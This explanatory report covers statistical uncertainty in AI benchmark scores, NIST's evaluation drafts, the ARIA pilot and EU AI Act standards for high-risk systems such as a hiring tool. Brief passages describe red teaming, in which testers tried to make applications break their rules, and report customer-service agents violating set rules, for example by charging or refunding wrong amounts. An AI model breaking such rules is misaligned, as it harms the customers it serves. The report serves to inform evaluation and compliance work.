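The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into a figure. For an answer that is correct with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for the easier applications and 0.25 for the harder ones, or 0.17 on average. With 1,000 answers about these same 100 applications, the standard error is

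√(0.17 / 1000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

For the wider population, the company must add the variation between applications. Each application's success rate, 0.9 or 0.5, is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, and the square of 0.2 is 0.04. Since the company has only 100 applications, however often it asks about them, the standard error becomes

√(0.04 / 100 + 0.17 / 1000) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

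A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 67.4 to 72.6 per cent for the benchmark and 65.3 to 74.7 per cent for the wider population. More repetitions would do little to narrow the second interval. With 100 repetitions per application instead of 10, the standard error would fall only from 2.4 points to just over 2.0, and the company would have to add applications to bring it below 2.0.

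Treating the 1,000 answers as if they came from 1,000 different applications gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is much too small for a claim about future applicants.

### Does a three-point lead mean anything?

Suppose the second model scores 73 per cent on the same benchmark, and its results vary about as much as the first model's. Its 3-point lead is larger than the first score's margin of 2.6 points, but doesn't establish that the second model is better, because the second score is uncertain too.

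Together the two uncertainties give the difference a standard error of about 1.8 points on the benchmark itself. The 95 per cent interval for the lead runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. The second model is probably better on these 100 applications, but because the interval includes zero, the result falls short of the usual standard of evidence. With 15 repetitions of each question, a lead of 3 points would just meet that standard.

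The claim about future applications is weaker still. If an application's difficulty for one model is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points and the interval runs from −3.6 to 9.6. With only 100 applications, more repetitions would not be enough to establish a 3-point lead. At 10 repetitions each, the company would need nearly 500 applications.

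The standard error of the difference is smaller if the same applications are difficult for both models. An unusually hard selection then lowers both scores, and much of its effect disappears from the difference. In the extreme case, where the second model is ahead by the same amount on every application, the standard error falls back to about 1.8 points. So the company should calculate the difference for each application and use the variation in those differences to estimate the standard error. It can do this only if it kept the results for each application, which is a good reason to follow NIST's advice on record-keeping.

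None of these calculations shows whether a 3-point difference matters. If the second model costs five times as much, the company might reasonably choose the first even after proving that the second is slightly more accurate.

### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes its use in defence testing, where results from the same day tend to be similar and testers want conclusions that hold beyond the few days they observed. Answers to the same benchmark question are similar in the same way.

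In a simple textbook form, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d, where d comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the language model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when p is 50 per cent, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. The method is "mixed" because it combines a fixed quantity for each language model, its ability, with random quantities, the difficulties, which the analyst treats as a sample from a larger population. It is "generalised" because it can handle outcomes such as right or wrong, which ordinary linear regression fits poorly.

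The hiring example fits the formula with an ability of about 1.1 and difficulties of −1.1 for the easier applications and 1.1 for the harder ones. This gives log-odds of 2.2 and 0, which correspond to success rates of 90 and 50 per cent. If the ability rose by 0.2, success would increase from 90 to about 92 per cent on the easier applications and from 50 to about 55 per cent on the harder ones. The harder ones change more because the model has more room to improve on them. To estimate generalised accuracy, the analyst averages the probability of success over the whole distribution of difficulty.

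The method requires more assumptions than a simple average. One is that question difficulty follows a normal distribution, with most questions near the middle, but the applications in the example fall into two groups, easy and hard. An analyst who plotted the estimated difficulties would see the two groups and could choose a more suitable model. NIST considers being able to check assumptions this way an advantage of the method, but a company that skips the check may publish an interval that is too narrow.

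### What 22 models and three benchmarks showed

NIST tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares the mixed model with two simpler methods.

The first simple method averages the scores on all the questions and estimates the standard error by dividing the scores' standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide because it includes uncertainty from sampling questions, even though a fixed benchmark's questions don't change. Its intervals for generalised accuracy were valid but wider than necessary. The second simple method narrowed them by making better use of repeated runs,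 and the mixed model narrowed them further. All three methods gave similar estimates of accuracy.

NIST also found that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A leaderboard could therefore rank two models correctly on its own questions, yet a buyer would have little reason to expect the same order on new ones.

The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers had labelled the questions' difficulty from undergraduate to expert level, but these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, an evaluator should be cautious about inferring that a model has expert ability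 because it answered questions labelled "expert".

In another comparison, a set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the tables, the models answered more consistently when a question was repeated, but their results varied more from one question to the next. The reverse was true for the logical arguments. Under the formula in the worked example, adding questions would do most to improve the estimate for the tables, while repeating questions would be relatively more useful for the arguments.

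### The complaint about reliability

Researchers at Princeton University liked the structure of NIST's benchmark draft, AI 800-2, but thought it concentrated too much on what models can do and too little on whether they do it reliably. They pointed out that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework makes "valid and reliable" the basis of trustworthy AI. The draft mentions robustness but is mainly about capability.

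To illustrate the problem, the worked example uses three models that all score 70 per cent on the same 100 applications, with 10 repetitions each.

| Pattern of answers | Standard error for these applications | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on 70 applications, always wrong on 30 | 0 points | 4.6 points |
| Right 90% of the time on half, 50% on the other half | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
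| Right 70% of the time on every application | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

The third model has the most precise score for the wider population, but it may be the worst one to use because it could accept an application in the morning and reject the same one in the afternoon. The first model treats the same application the same way every time. Its 30 failures may also have something in common, such as foreign qualifications, and the company could send applications of that kind to a human recruiter. If the evaluator reports only "70 per cent", the company can't see this difference between the models.

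The Princeton team studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and repeated each task five times. They used 12 measures in four groups, drawing on engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial control:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves in the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes with changes, such as a reworded instruction or a failed connection.
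- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone rephrased a request. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong.

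The team also found that mistakes in a benchmark can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. Some of the official answers in τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, were wrong, so an agent that confidently gave the right answer was marked as both wrong and overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors, almost all the agents' predictability scores improved.

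They wanted NIST to make reliability a separate objective and a fifth principle of protocol design. Evaluators would repeat every task, vary the wording and conditions, ask the system how confident it is, and read transcripts for dangerous mistakes. In the customer service test, transcripts showed that the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which an accuracy score would not reveal. The researchers added that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy might be good enough to assist a person but too unreliable to work alone.

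These preliminary findings came from a small number of benchmarks. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed. The four dimensions are only partly independent of capability, although the team describes them as independent, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. The argument for repeating tasks holds whatever the size of the gap, because an evaluator who runs each task once cannot know whether a failure would happen again.

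NIST has not yet answered the comment in a revised AI 800-2. AI 800-3, published six weeks earlier, already addressed part of it. Its mixed model separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions, but does not account for the severity of mistakes. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended several trials per question, but its guidance does not cover the reliability of agents and refers readers to the Princeton team's research paper.

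### Planning tests for a whole system

The TEVV-Athlon draft, NIST AI 200-2, covers much more than benchmarks. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Engineers usually use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that it suits its intended use. A hiring tool can pass verification and fail validation if the specification left out something recruiters need. Usage varies, though, and NIST asked for comments on its definitions.

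The draft sets out a four-stage method that starts from an organisation's own objectives and ends with a customised assessment, the "TEVV-Athlon". In this assessment, the evaluator tests a system through "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what the organisation wants to measure. For the hiring company, an Event might be a morning in which recruiters use the program on real vacancies, and a Tool might be a questionnaire afterwards. The data could contribute to a Block on how far recruiters rely on the program's advice.

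NIST intends the method to work for everything from simple statistical models to agents, which makes it useful for a company whose product does not fit the benchmark guidance. However, two companies with similar products may design quite different assessments, so a buyer cannot easily compare their results. A company could include reliability among its objectives, but it could also choose objectives on which it expects to do well.

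### The ARIA pilot

NIST had already tried combining three levels of testing in the pilot of its ARIA programme, and it published the results as NIST AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025). In model testing, each application received a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose and then answered questions about the experience.

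The scenarios were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, the application had to respect a user's diet, which represented problems of personalisation such as harmful bias. Pathfinder gave travel advice and represented the risk that a model confidently states something false, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu, an example from NIST's instructions to the red team.

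An application could break the rules by giving out prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. Counting both as violations is a good design, because a chatbot that refused to discuss television would never reveal a spoiler but would be useless.

Seven people annotated 508 conversations, and their work showed that it can be hard to decide whether a rule has been broken. In one set of 964 risk annotations, they found a violation in 185 cases and none in 445, and could not decide in 111. In the remaining 223, the question did not arise or an earlier answer had left it open. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, they found 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Violations made up 29 per cent of the clear decisions in the first set and 18 per cent in the second. A company that relied on human judgements like these would need to check how well its annotators agree before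 trusting the total.

NIST combined the annotations and users' answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, called the Contextual Robustness Index. A higher score means greater risk. NIST published one example for each scenario.

| Example | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Application B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
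| Application C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications with one another because each had a different task. Comparing the levels within each application is more informative. Application B looked fairly safe on the fixed prompts but did worst with ordinary users, while Application C had the opposite pattern. A company that ran only one kind of test could have missed the main problem with either application. In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels, so good results on other tests did not cancel out a bad one.

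The scores do not yet come with measures of uncertainty, which NIST is still developing. The substitutes may also lack construct validity. An application's refusal to reveal the end of a television series does not show that it would refuse to explain how to make a poison, because developers may train it much more heavily to refuse the second request, and attackers may try much harder to get an answer.

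### Tests that developers cannot see in advance

Once a public benchmark's questions are on the internet, a model may learn them in training and score highly by remembering the answers. To prevent this, the AI Technology Evaluation platform keeps its test data hidden from developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains, and begins with models that process images as well as text. A post by the company iQuasar, *NIST Just Took a Major Step Toward Trustworthy AI*, lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, with testing due to start in August 2026.

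Secrecy makes the scores more trustworthy in one respect, but it also makes them harder to check. Outsiders found the τ-bench errors because they could examine the answers. If a hidden test contains similar errors, only NIST can find them, at least until it retires the questions and publishes them. Developers can also learn something about a hidden test from repeated scores, so NIST would need to limit attempts or replace the questions from time to time.

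### Measuring how much AI helps people

A benchmark measures what a model can do by itself, but for some dangers, how much the model helps a person matters more. A model might answer expert questions about viruses and still give little help to a novice who does not know what to ask or cannot carry out the steps in a laboratory.

In an uplift study, researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the AI system, while the other has only what people would otherwise use, such as an internet search. The difference in their results is the uplift. It depends heavily on what the second group can use, because a model that adds little for someone with a search engine may add a lot for someone with only a textbook.

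Testing people is expensive, so these studies are often small. If 24 of 40 participants succeed with AI and 16 of another 40 succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but the standard error is about 11 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from slightly below zero to more than 40 points, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people, or 160 in each group.

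Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and found methodological problems at every stage. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and careful version control of the test equipment. Version control is especially useful with AI because a developer may update a model halfway through a study, leaving early and late participants using different versions.

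The CAISSI draft on uplift studies, NIST SP 2400-801, followed in November, and NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027. Commenters may raise the difficulty of choosing participants and tasks. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use a safer task that requires similar skills, and they recruit students or paid volunteers instead of people who want to cause harm. A determined attacker might spend months on a problem that a volunteer abandons after a day, so the measured uplift could be too low.

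## How does a European standard come to count as compliance with the AI Act?

A European standard counts towards compliance with the AI Act once the European Commission has requested it, national standards bodies have approved it, and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard then creates only a presumption of compliance, which an authority can disprove. In October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, became the first standard to complete this procedure.

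Since 1985, the EU has followed a policy called the New Approach. As the European Ombudsman describes it, legislation contains only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. For example, a law on toys can forbid parts that a small child could choke on, and a standard can describe how to test for them. When toys change, engineers can revise the test without waiting for a new law.

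The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI systems, which face its strictest duties because of how they are used or what products they are part of. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure or test. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, technical standards are meant to provide concrete ways of meeting such requirements. The hiring tool from the earlier sections is high-risk because Annex III lists software that filters job applications. Its maker has to work out whether a tool that finds only half of the qualified applicants is accurate enough.

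The AI Act also extends this method beyond product safety. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards, or the CE mark that manufacturers put on compliant products, to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. A laboratory can check whether a toy part is small enough to swallow, but to check whether a hiring tool is fair to women, someone first has to choose between definitions of bias that give opposite answers.

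### From request to citation

Regulation 1025/2012 sets the procedure, which begins with a standardisation request, a formal Commission decision that states what the standards must cover and sets a deadline. The Commission must consult a committee of national representatives before adopting a request, and the standards bodies may refuse it.

The European Commission made its first request on AI, known as M/593, to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, and they accepted it. The EU did not adopt the AI Act until June 2024, so the drafters began without a final law. In 2025 the Commission updated the request to match the adopted text, in a decision known as M/613.

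The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Eight correspond to requirements for the AI system itself: risk management, data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are conformity assessment and quality management in the developer's organisation.

| Step | Who acts | When it happened for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | Commission | May 2023, updated in 2025 |
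| Drafting | Working group 2 of JTC 21 | Draft complete in October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Opened on 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | Reference published on 14 October 2026 |

Drafting took the longest. Almost two and a half years passed between the first request and the public enquiry, and less than a year between the enquiry and the citation.

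JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Several EU officials attend its meetings as "European Counsellors". They do not write the text, but they can warn the drafters early if it departs from the Act. This helps both sides because the Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard.

European standards bodies normally prefer to adopt an international standard if a suitable one exists, and ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management. The Commission decided that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard focused on complying with the Act. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its work, but the certificate does not give it the presumption of conformity with the Act.

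In the public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on the draft in their own countries. The Greek body, for example, posted CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). When the enquiry opened, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18286* (2025), listed 31 January 2027 as the publication date. The drafters then revised the text, and the formal vote closed in June 2026, according to a later iTeh Standards entry. The standard was published about half a year before the listed date.

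After a standard is adopted, the Commission compares it with the law. If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's reference (its number and title) in the Official Journal. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described EN 18286 as the first harmonised European standard for the Act. This was correct, because a standard can be harmonised before the Commission cites it. But no company could claim a presumption of conformity from EN 18286 until the Commission cited it three months later in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the decision's publication to 14 October.

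The Official Journal does not print the standard itself, and companies usually buy a copy. This practice is controversial because citation gives a standard legal effect. In a case about toy safety standards, the EU's Court of Justice held on 5 March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that the Commission should have given two organisations access to the standards they had requested.

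### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk AI, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Section 2 contains the eight subjects that concern the system itself. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a similar presumption for their own duties. RGPD's *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* reproduces the article as amended in 2026.

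The words "to the extent" mean that a company can rely on a standard only for the requirements it covers. Suppose a cited standard on data calls for the hiring company to check that its old applications include enough women, but does not cover the labels that mark some applicants as qualified. The company could rely on the standard for the mix of applicants. It would have to justify the labels itself, which could be difficult if they only recorded whom earlier recruiters had hired. To show such limits, each cited AI standard is to have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

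Article 40 also applies to parts of standards, so a company can follow some clauses and use its own methods for the rest. A company that says it follows a standard, or part of one, but skips the required tests gets no presumption of conformity.

A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but an authority can rebut that presumption with evidence. If an authority tests the hiring tool and finds that it rejects almost everyone with a foreign degree, the authority can use that result to show that the tool breaks the Act, even though the company followed the standard. Some descriptions make the presumption sound stronger than it is, such as the European Ombudsman's statement that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant".

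A national government or the European Parliament can also challenge a harmonised standard itself, by formally objecting under Regulation 1025/2012 that it does not satisfy the law it supports. The Commission may then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference. If it does, every company that relied on the standard loses some or all of the presumption of conformity, whereas evidence about one hiring tool affects only that tool.

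Companies can comply in other ways. Article 40 does not require developers to test their products against harmonised standards, although the summary of *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* says the Act will require this. The hiring company could use NIST's guidance, an international standard or its own method, as long as it can show that the result meets the Act.

The presumption applies only to the AI Act. A rejected applicant can still sue under employment discrimination law even if the tool conforms to a cited standard.

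### A gap over quality management

EN 18286, the first cited standard, is a poor fit for Article 40. It supports Article 17, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. Article 17 is in Section 3 of the chapter, but the presumption in Article 40(1) covers Section 2.

The EU had a chance to close this gap when it amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 40(1) unchanged and added a paragraph to Article 40(2). The new paragraph directs the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws at the same time. It mentions a presumption of conformity for the duties in Section 3 as well as the requirements in Section 2.

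One can reasonably argue that the presumption now extends to Article 17. The new paragraph is written as if standards can create a presumption for Section 3 duties. The Commission also requested a standard on quality management, assessed it and cited it, which it would have had little reason to do if the citation had no legal effect. CEN-CENELEC likewise presents EN 18286 as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17".

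The counterargument is that the new paragraph only instructs the Commission to request more standards, and is mainly about products that fall under two laws, such as a medical device that contains AI. The hiring tool is not such a product. The same amendment also added a reference to Article 17, on quality management, to the rules on conformity assessment, which suggests that the legislators would have mentioned quality management in the new paragraph if they had wanted it to apply there.

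The legal effect of citing a standard comes from the underlying law, so an implementing decision that publishes the reference cannot widen the presumption of conformity that Parliament and the Council wrote into the Act. These decisions are usually short. For example, a European Commission (2026) decision on digital product passports has an article that publishes the references, an article on entry into force and an annex that lists the standards.

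The wording of Article 40(1), taken alone, better supports the narrow reading. That reading would probably make little difference to a careful company. Following EN 18286 would still be very good evidence of compliance, because an authority would find it awkward to reject procedures that follow a standard the Commission has examined and endorsed. The narrow reading would matter more in a close case, where the authority and the company disagree about whether the procedures are adequate and the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

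### When the Commission can write the rules itself

If suitable standards are missing, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are technical rules with a similar legal effect. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets out the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- No European standards body accepted the request.
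- The standards bodies missed the deadline.
- The standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period. A missed deadline is therefore not enough if a usable standard is nearly ready.

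The condition about fundamental rights addresses the worry that engineers will treat fairness as a purely technical matter. Suppose JTC 21 delivered an accuracy standard that required only one overall score, with no comparison between men and women. The hiring company could report 70 per cent accuracy and leave out the selection ratio of 0.64. The Commission could decline to cite the standard and, if no better one was likely soon, write its own rules on comparing groups.

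To adopt a specification, the Commission has to consult an advisory forum of outside interests while drafting, inform the committee of national representatives that it considers the conditions met, and put the final text to a vote of national governments' representatives. A government that later finds the specification inadequate can ask the Commission to amend it.

Common specifications put more pressure on companies than harmonised standards do. A company that does not follow them must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent, while Article 40 imposes no such duty on a company that does not follow a standard. Common specifications are also meant to be temporary, and the Commission must repeal them when it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

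Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications for the requirements in Section 2 and the duties for general-purpose models, but not for the quality management requirements in Article 17. If the national bodies had voted down EN 18286, developers would have had to interpret Article 17 themselves or wait for another draft.

### Who has to assess the system

A developer must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the market. In some cases it does the assessment itself, and in others it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. Cited standards affect which route applies for some types of system but not others, as the European Commission's *Article 43* explains.

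| Type of system | If the developer has fully applied the relevant cited standards | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | It chooses between assessing itself and using a notified body | A notified body must assess the system |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit | It assesses itself | It assesses itself |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys | It follows the product law, which may allow it to assess itself | It follows the product law, but cannot use an option to assess itself that depends on standards |

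Common specifications can take the place of cited standards in all three rows.

If no standard exists for a biometric system, the developer has to find and pay a notified body and wait for the result of its assessment. The body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, and continues to supervise the quality management system afterwards. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the developer needs a notified body only for the restricted part. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

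EN 18286 alone does not let a biometrics company avoid assessment by a notified body. Article 43 offers the choice of self-assessment to developers who have used standards to show compliance with Section 2, but EN 18286 covers quality management, which is in Section 3. The company needs cited standards on accuracy, data, human oversight and the other requirements for the system itself.

The rule is different for products, because some EU safety laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The toy maker in the earlier example might assess an ordinary doll this way. If it adds a high-risk AI system to the doll, it can still do this only if it also applies cited AI standards, or common specifications, for all the requirements in Section 2. The 2026 amendment makes clear that adding AI does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body,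 but it may still have to use one while some of the AI standards are missing.

The amendment also requires assessments of these products to cover the quality management system. Notified bodies that already assess a product under its own safety law may check the AI requirements too, if they have shown the necessary competence and independence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

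The European Union has moved machinery from this group to a list of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. It also told the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those cited under the AI Act.

Developers of hiring tools always assess their own compliance. The Commission has the power to require assessment by a notified body instead, for hiring and the other uses in the second row. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough staff and resources.

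### The hiring tool with and without a cited standard

The duties for hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027. A version already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, so suppose the hiring company launches a new version in January 2028.

The provider assesses its own compliance. It checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, that its technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements in Section 2, and that it designed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, without needing approval from anyone outside the company.

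The company can follow EN 18286 for quality management. Suppose first that the Commission has cited no standard for accuracy. The company then has to decide what Article 15 means for its product and write down its reasons. It might choose recall, the share of qualified applicants the tool finds, as its main measure. It would then have to explain why a recall of 50 per cent is appropriate, perhaps because recruiters also read the applications the tool leaves off the shortlist.

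In March a rejected applicant complains to the national market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on sale. The authority asks for the documentation and finds that the company tested only 100 applications, relied on labels from earlier recruiters and never compared men with women. The company has to persuade the authority that its method was good enough, without an agreed text to cite. The authority must give reasons before it orders changes or imposes a fine, but it can start by questioning the method.

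Suppose the Commission has cited an accuracy standard that specifies which measures to use, how many applications to test and how to compare groups. The company first has to prove that it followed the standard, which it can do with its test plan, its data and the result for each application. The authority must then presume that the tool meets Article 15 on the points the standard covers.

The authority can still win in three ways. It can find that the company departed from the standard, for instance by leaving out the applications the tool handled worst. It can raise a matter outside the standard's scope, such as the quality of the labels. Or it can produce evidence, perhaps from its own test on 1,000 applications, that the tool fails the legal requirement anyway. It cannot reject the tool merely because it prefers a different measure or a larger sample.

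| Question in the dispute | No cited standard on accuracy | Cited standard on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Was the test method suitable? | The company must justify it | The law presumes so, on the points the standard covers |
| Did the company carry out the method properly? | The company must show its records | The company must show its records |
| Is the tool accurate enough for its purpose? | The company must justify the result | If the standard sets a limit, the authority must disprove compliance; otherwise the company must justify the result |

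The last row shows a limit on how much a standard can help. If the standard describes how to measure recall but does not say what recall is acceptable, the company can be sure of its method but must still justify the figure of 50 per cent.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches by developers, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities misleading information. The second fine could apply to a company that falsely tells an authority it followed a standard.

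The company must repeat the conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the tool, and replacing the language model inside it could easily count as a substantial modification. If the tool continues to learn after its sale, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If the company used a cited standard, it can repeat the same tests on the new model and rely on the presumption of conformity again. Otherwise, it has to consider whether its earlier justification still holds, because a model with the same overall accuracy may make its mistakes on different applicants.

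## What do the European standards ask developers to measure?

The European standards for high-risk AI mostly specify what developers should test and record, and leave them to decide which results are good enough. Of the main texts, only EN 18286, on quality management, is finished. The standards on accuracy and robustness, which could settle some of the hiring company's hardest questions, are still at an early stage.

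| Text | Subject | AI Act article | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Final; the Commission cited it in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry; German comments closed on 11 November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Public enquiry began in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft; German edition due in January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft out for comment |
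| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | In preparation |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | In preparation |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Public enquiry began in May |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft; German edition dated November |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | In preparation in July |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In preparation in July |

The dates of the enquiry, when readers can comment on a draft, differ between countries. CEN and CENELEC dated the risk management draft May 2026, but *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, gave readers from 11 September to 11 November to comment. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the drafters finished the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry.

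iTeh Standards lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard. EN 18286 took a little over eight months from the start of its enquiry to adoption, and at that speed the cybersecurity standard would be about a week late. The logging standard's listed date is 30 May 2027. If the Commission then needs three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, the standard will take legal effect about three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

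### Where accuracy and robustness went

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and changed conditions. The developer must state the level of accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. If the hiring company reported only precision, it would have to explain why recall was not a relevant measure.

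JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in Part 2 of prEN 18229. An annex to the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), matches Part 2 to Article 15 of the AI Act, and Part 1 to the articles on logging, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 has since split the material into five parts. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list includes only the first three, which don't cover accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4, and another DIN page lists robustness as Part 5. Both German projects opened on 4 August 2026, and neither page includes a draft.

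The drafters can build on earlier work. ISS (2025), the Serbian standards body, took comments on the old Part 2 until 6 January 2026. However, the change of numbering is easy to miss. The page for Part 2 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency. An interim guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers readers to the old Part 2.

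A general standard on robustness is hard to write, because a system can be robust in one respect and fragile in another. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) separates "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that should stay stable, from "robustness to what", meaning the disturbance the system must withstand. Suppose the hiring company tests its tool on clean copies of 100 applications and then on poor scans of the same ones. On the scans, eight right answers become wrong and four wrong answers become right. The tool's accuracy is fairly robust to poor scans, falling only from 70 to 66 per cent. Its treatment of individuals is much less robust, because 12 applicants get a different answer.

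*Lost in Vagueness* found that the planned standards were too general to help a developer choose between such tests. It proposed layered standards, with general rules at the top and details for particular uses, types of data and models below. This would suit the hiring company, which needs to know about scanned CVs, not how cameras perform in fog. But the committee would have to write many more documents, and it has not yet finished the general ones.

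### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

EU lawmakers expected measurement to be a problem. Article 15(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. The Commission must work with interested groups and organisations such as metrology authorities, the public bodies that maintain units and methods of measurement. The duty is weak because it sets no deadline and does not require anyone to produce a benchmark. Developers do not have to use one unless a standard or another rule requires it.

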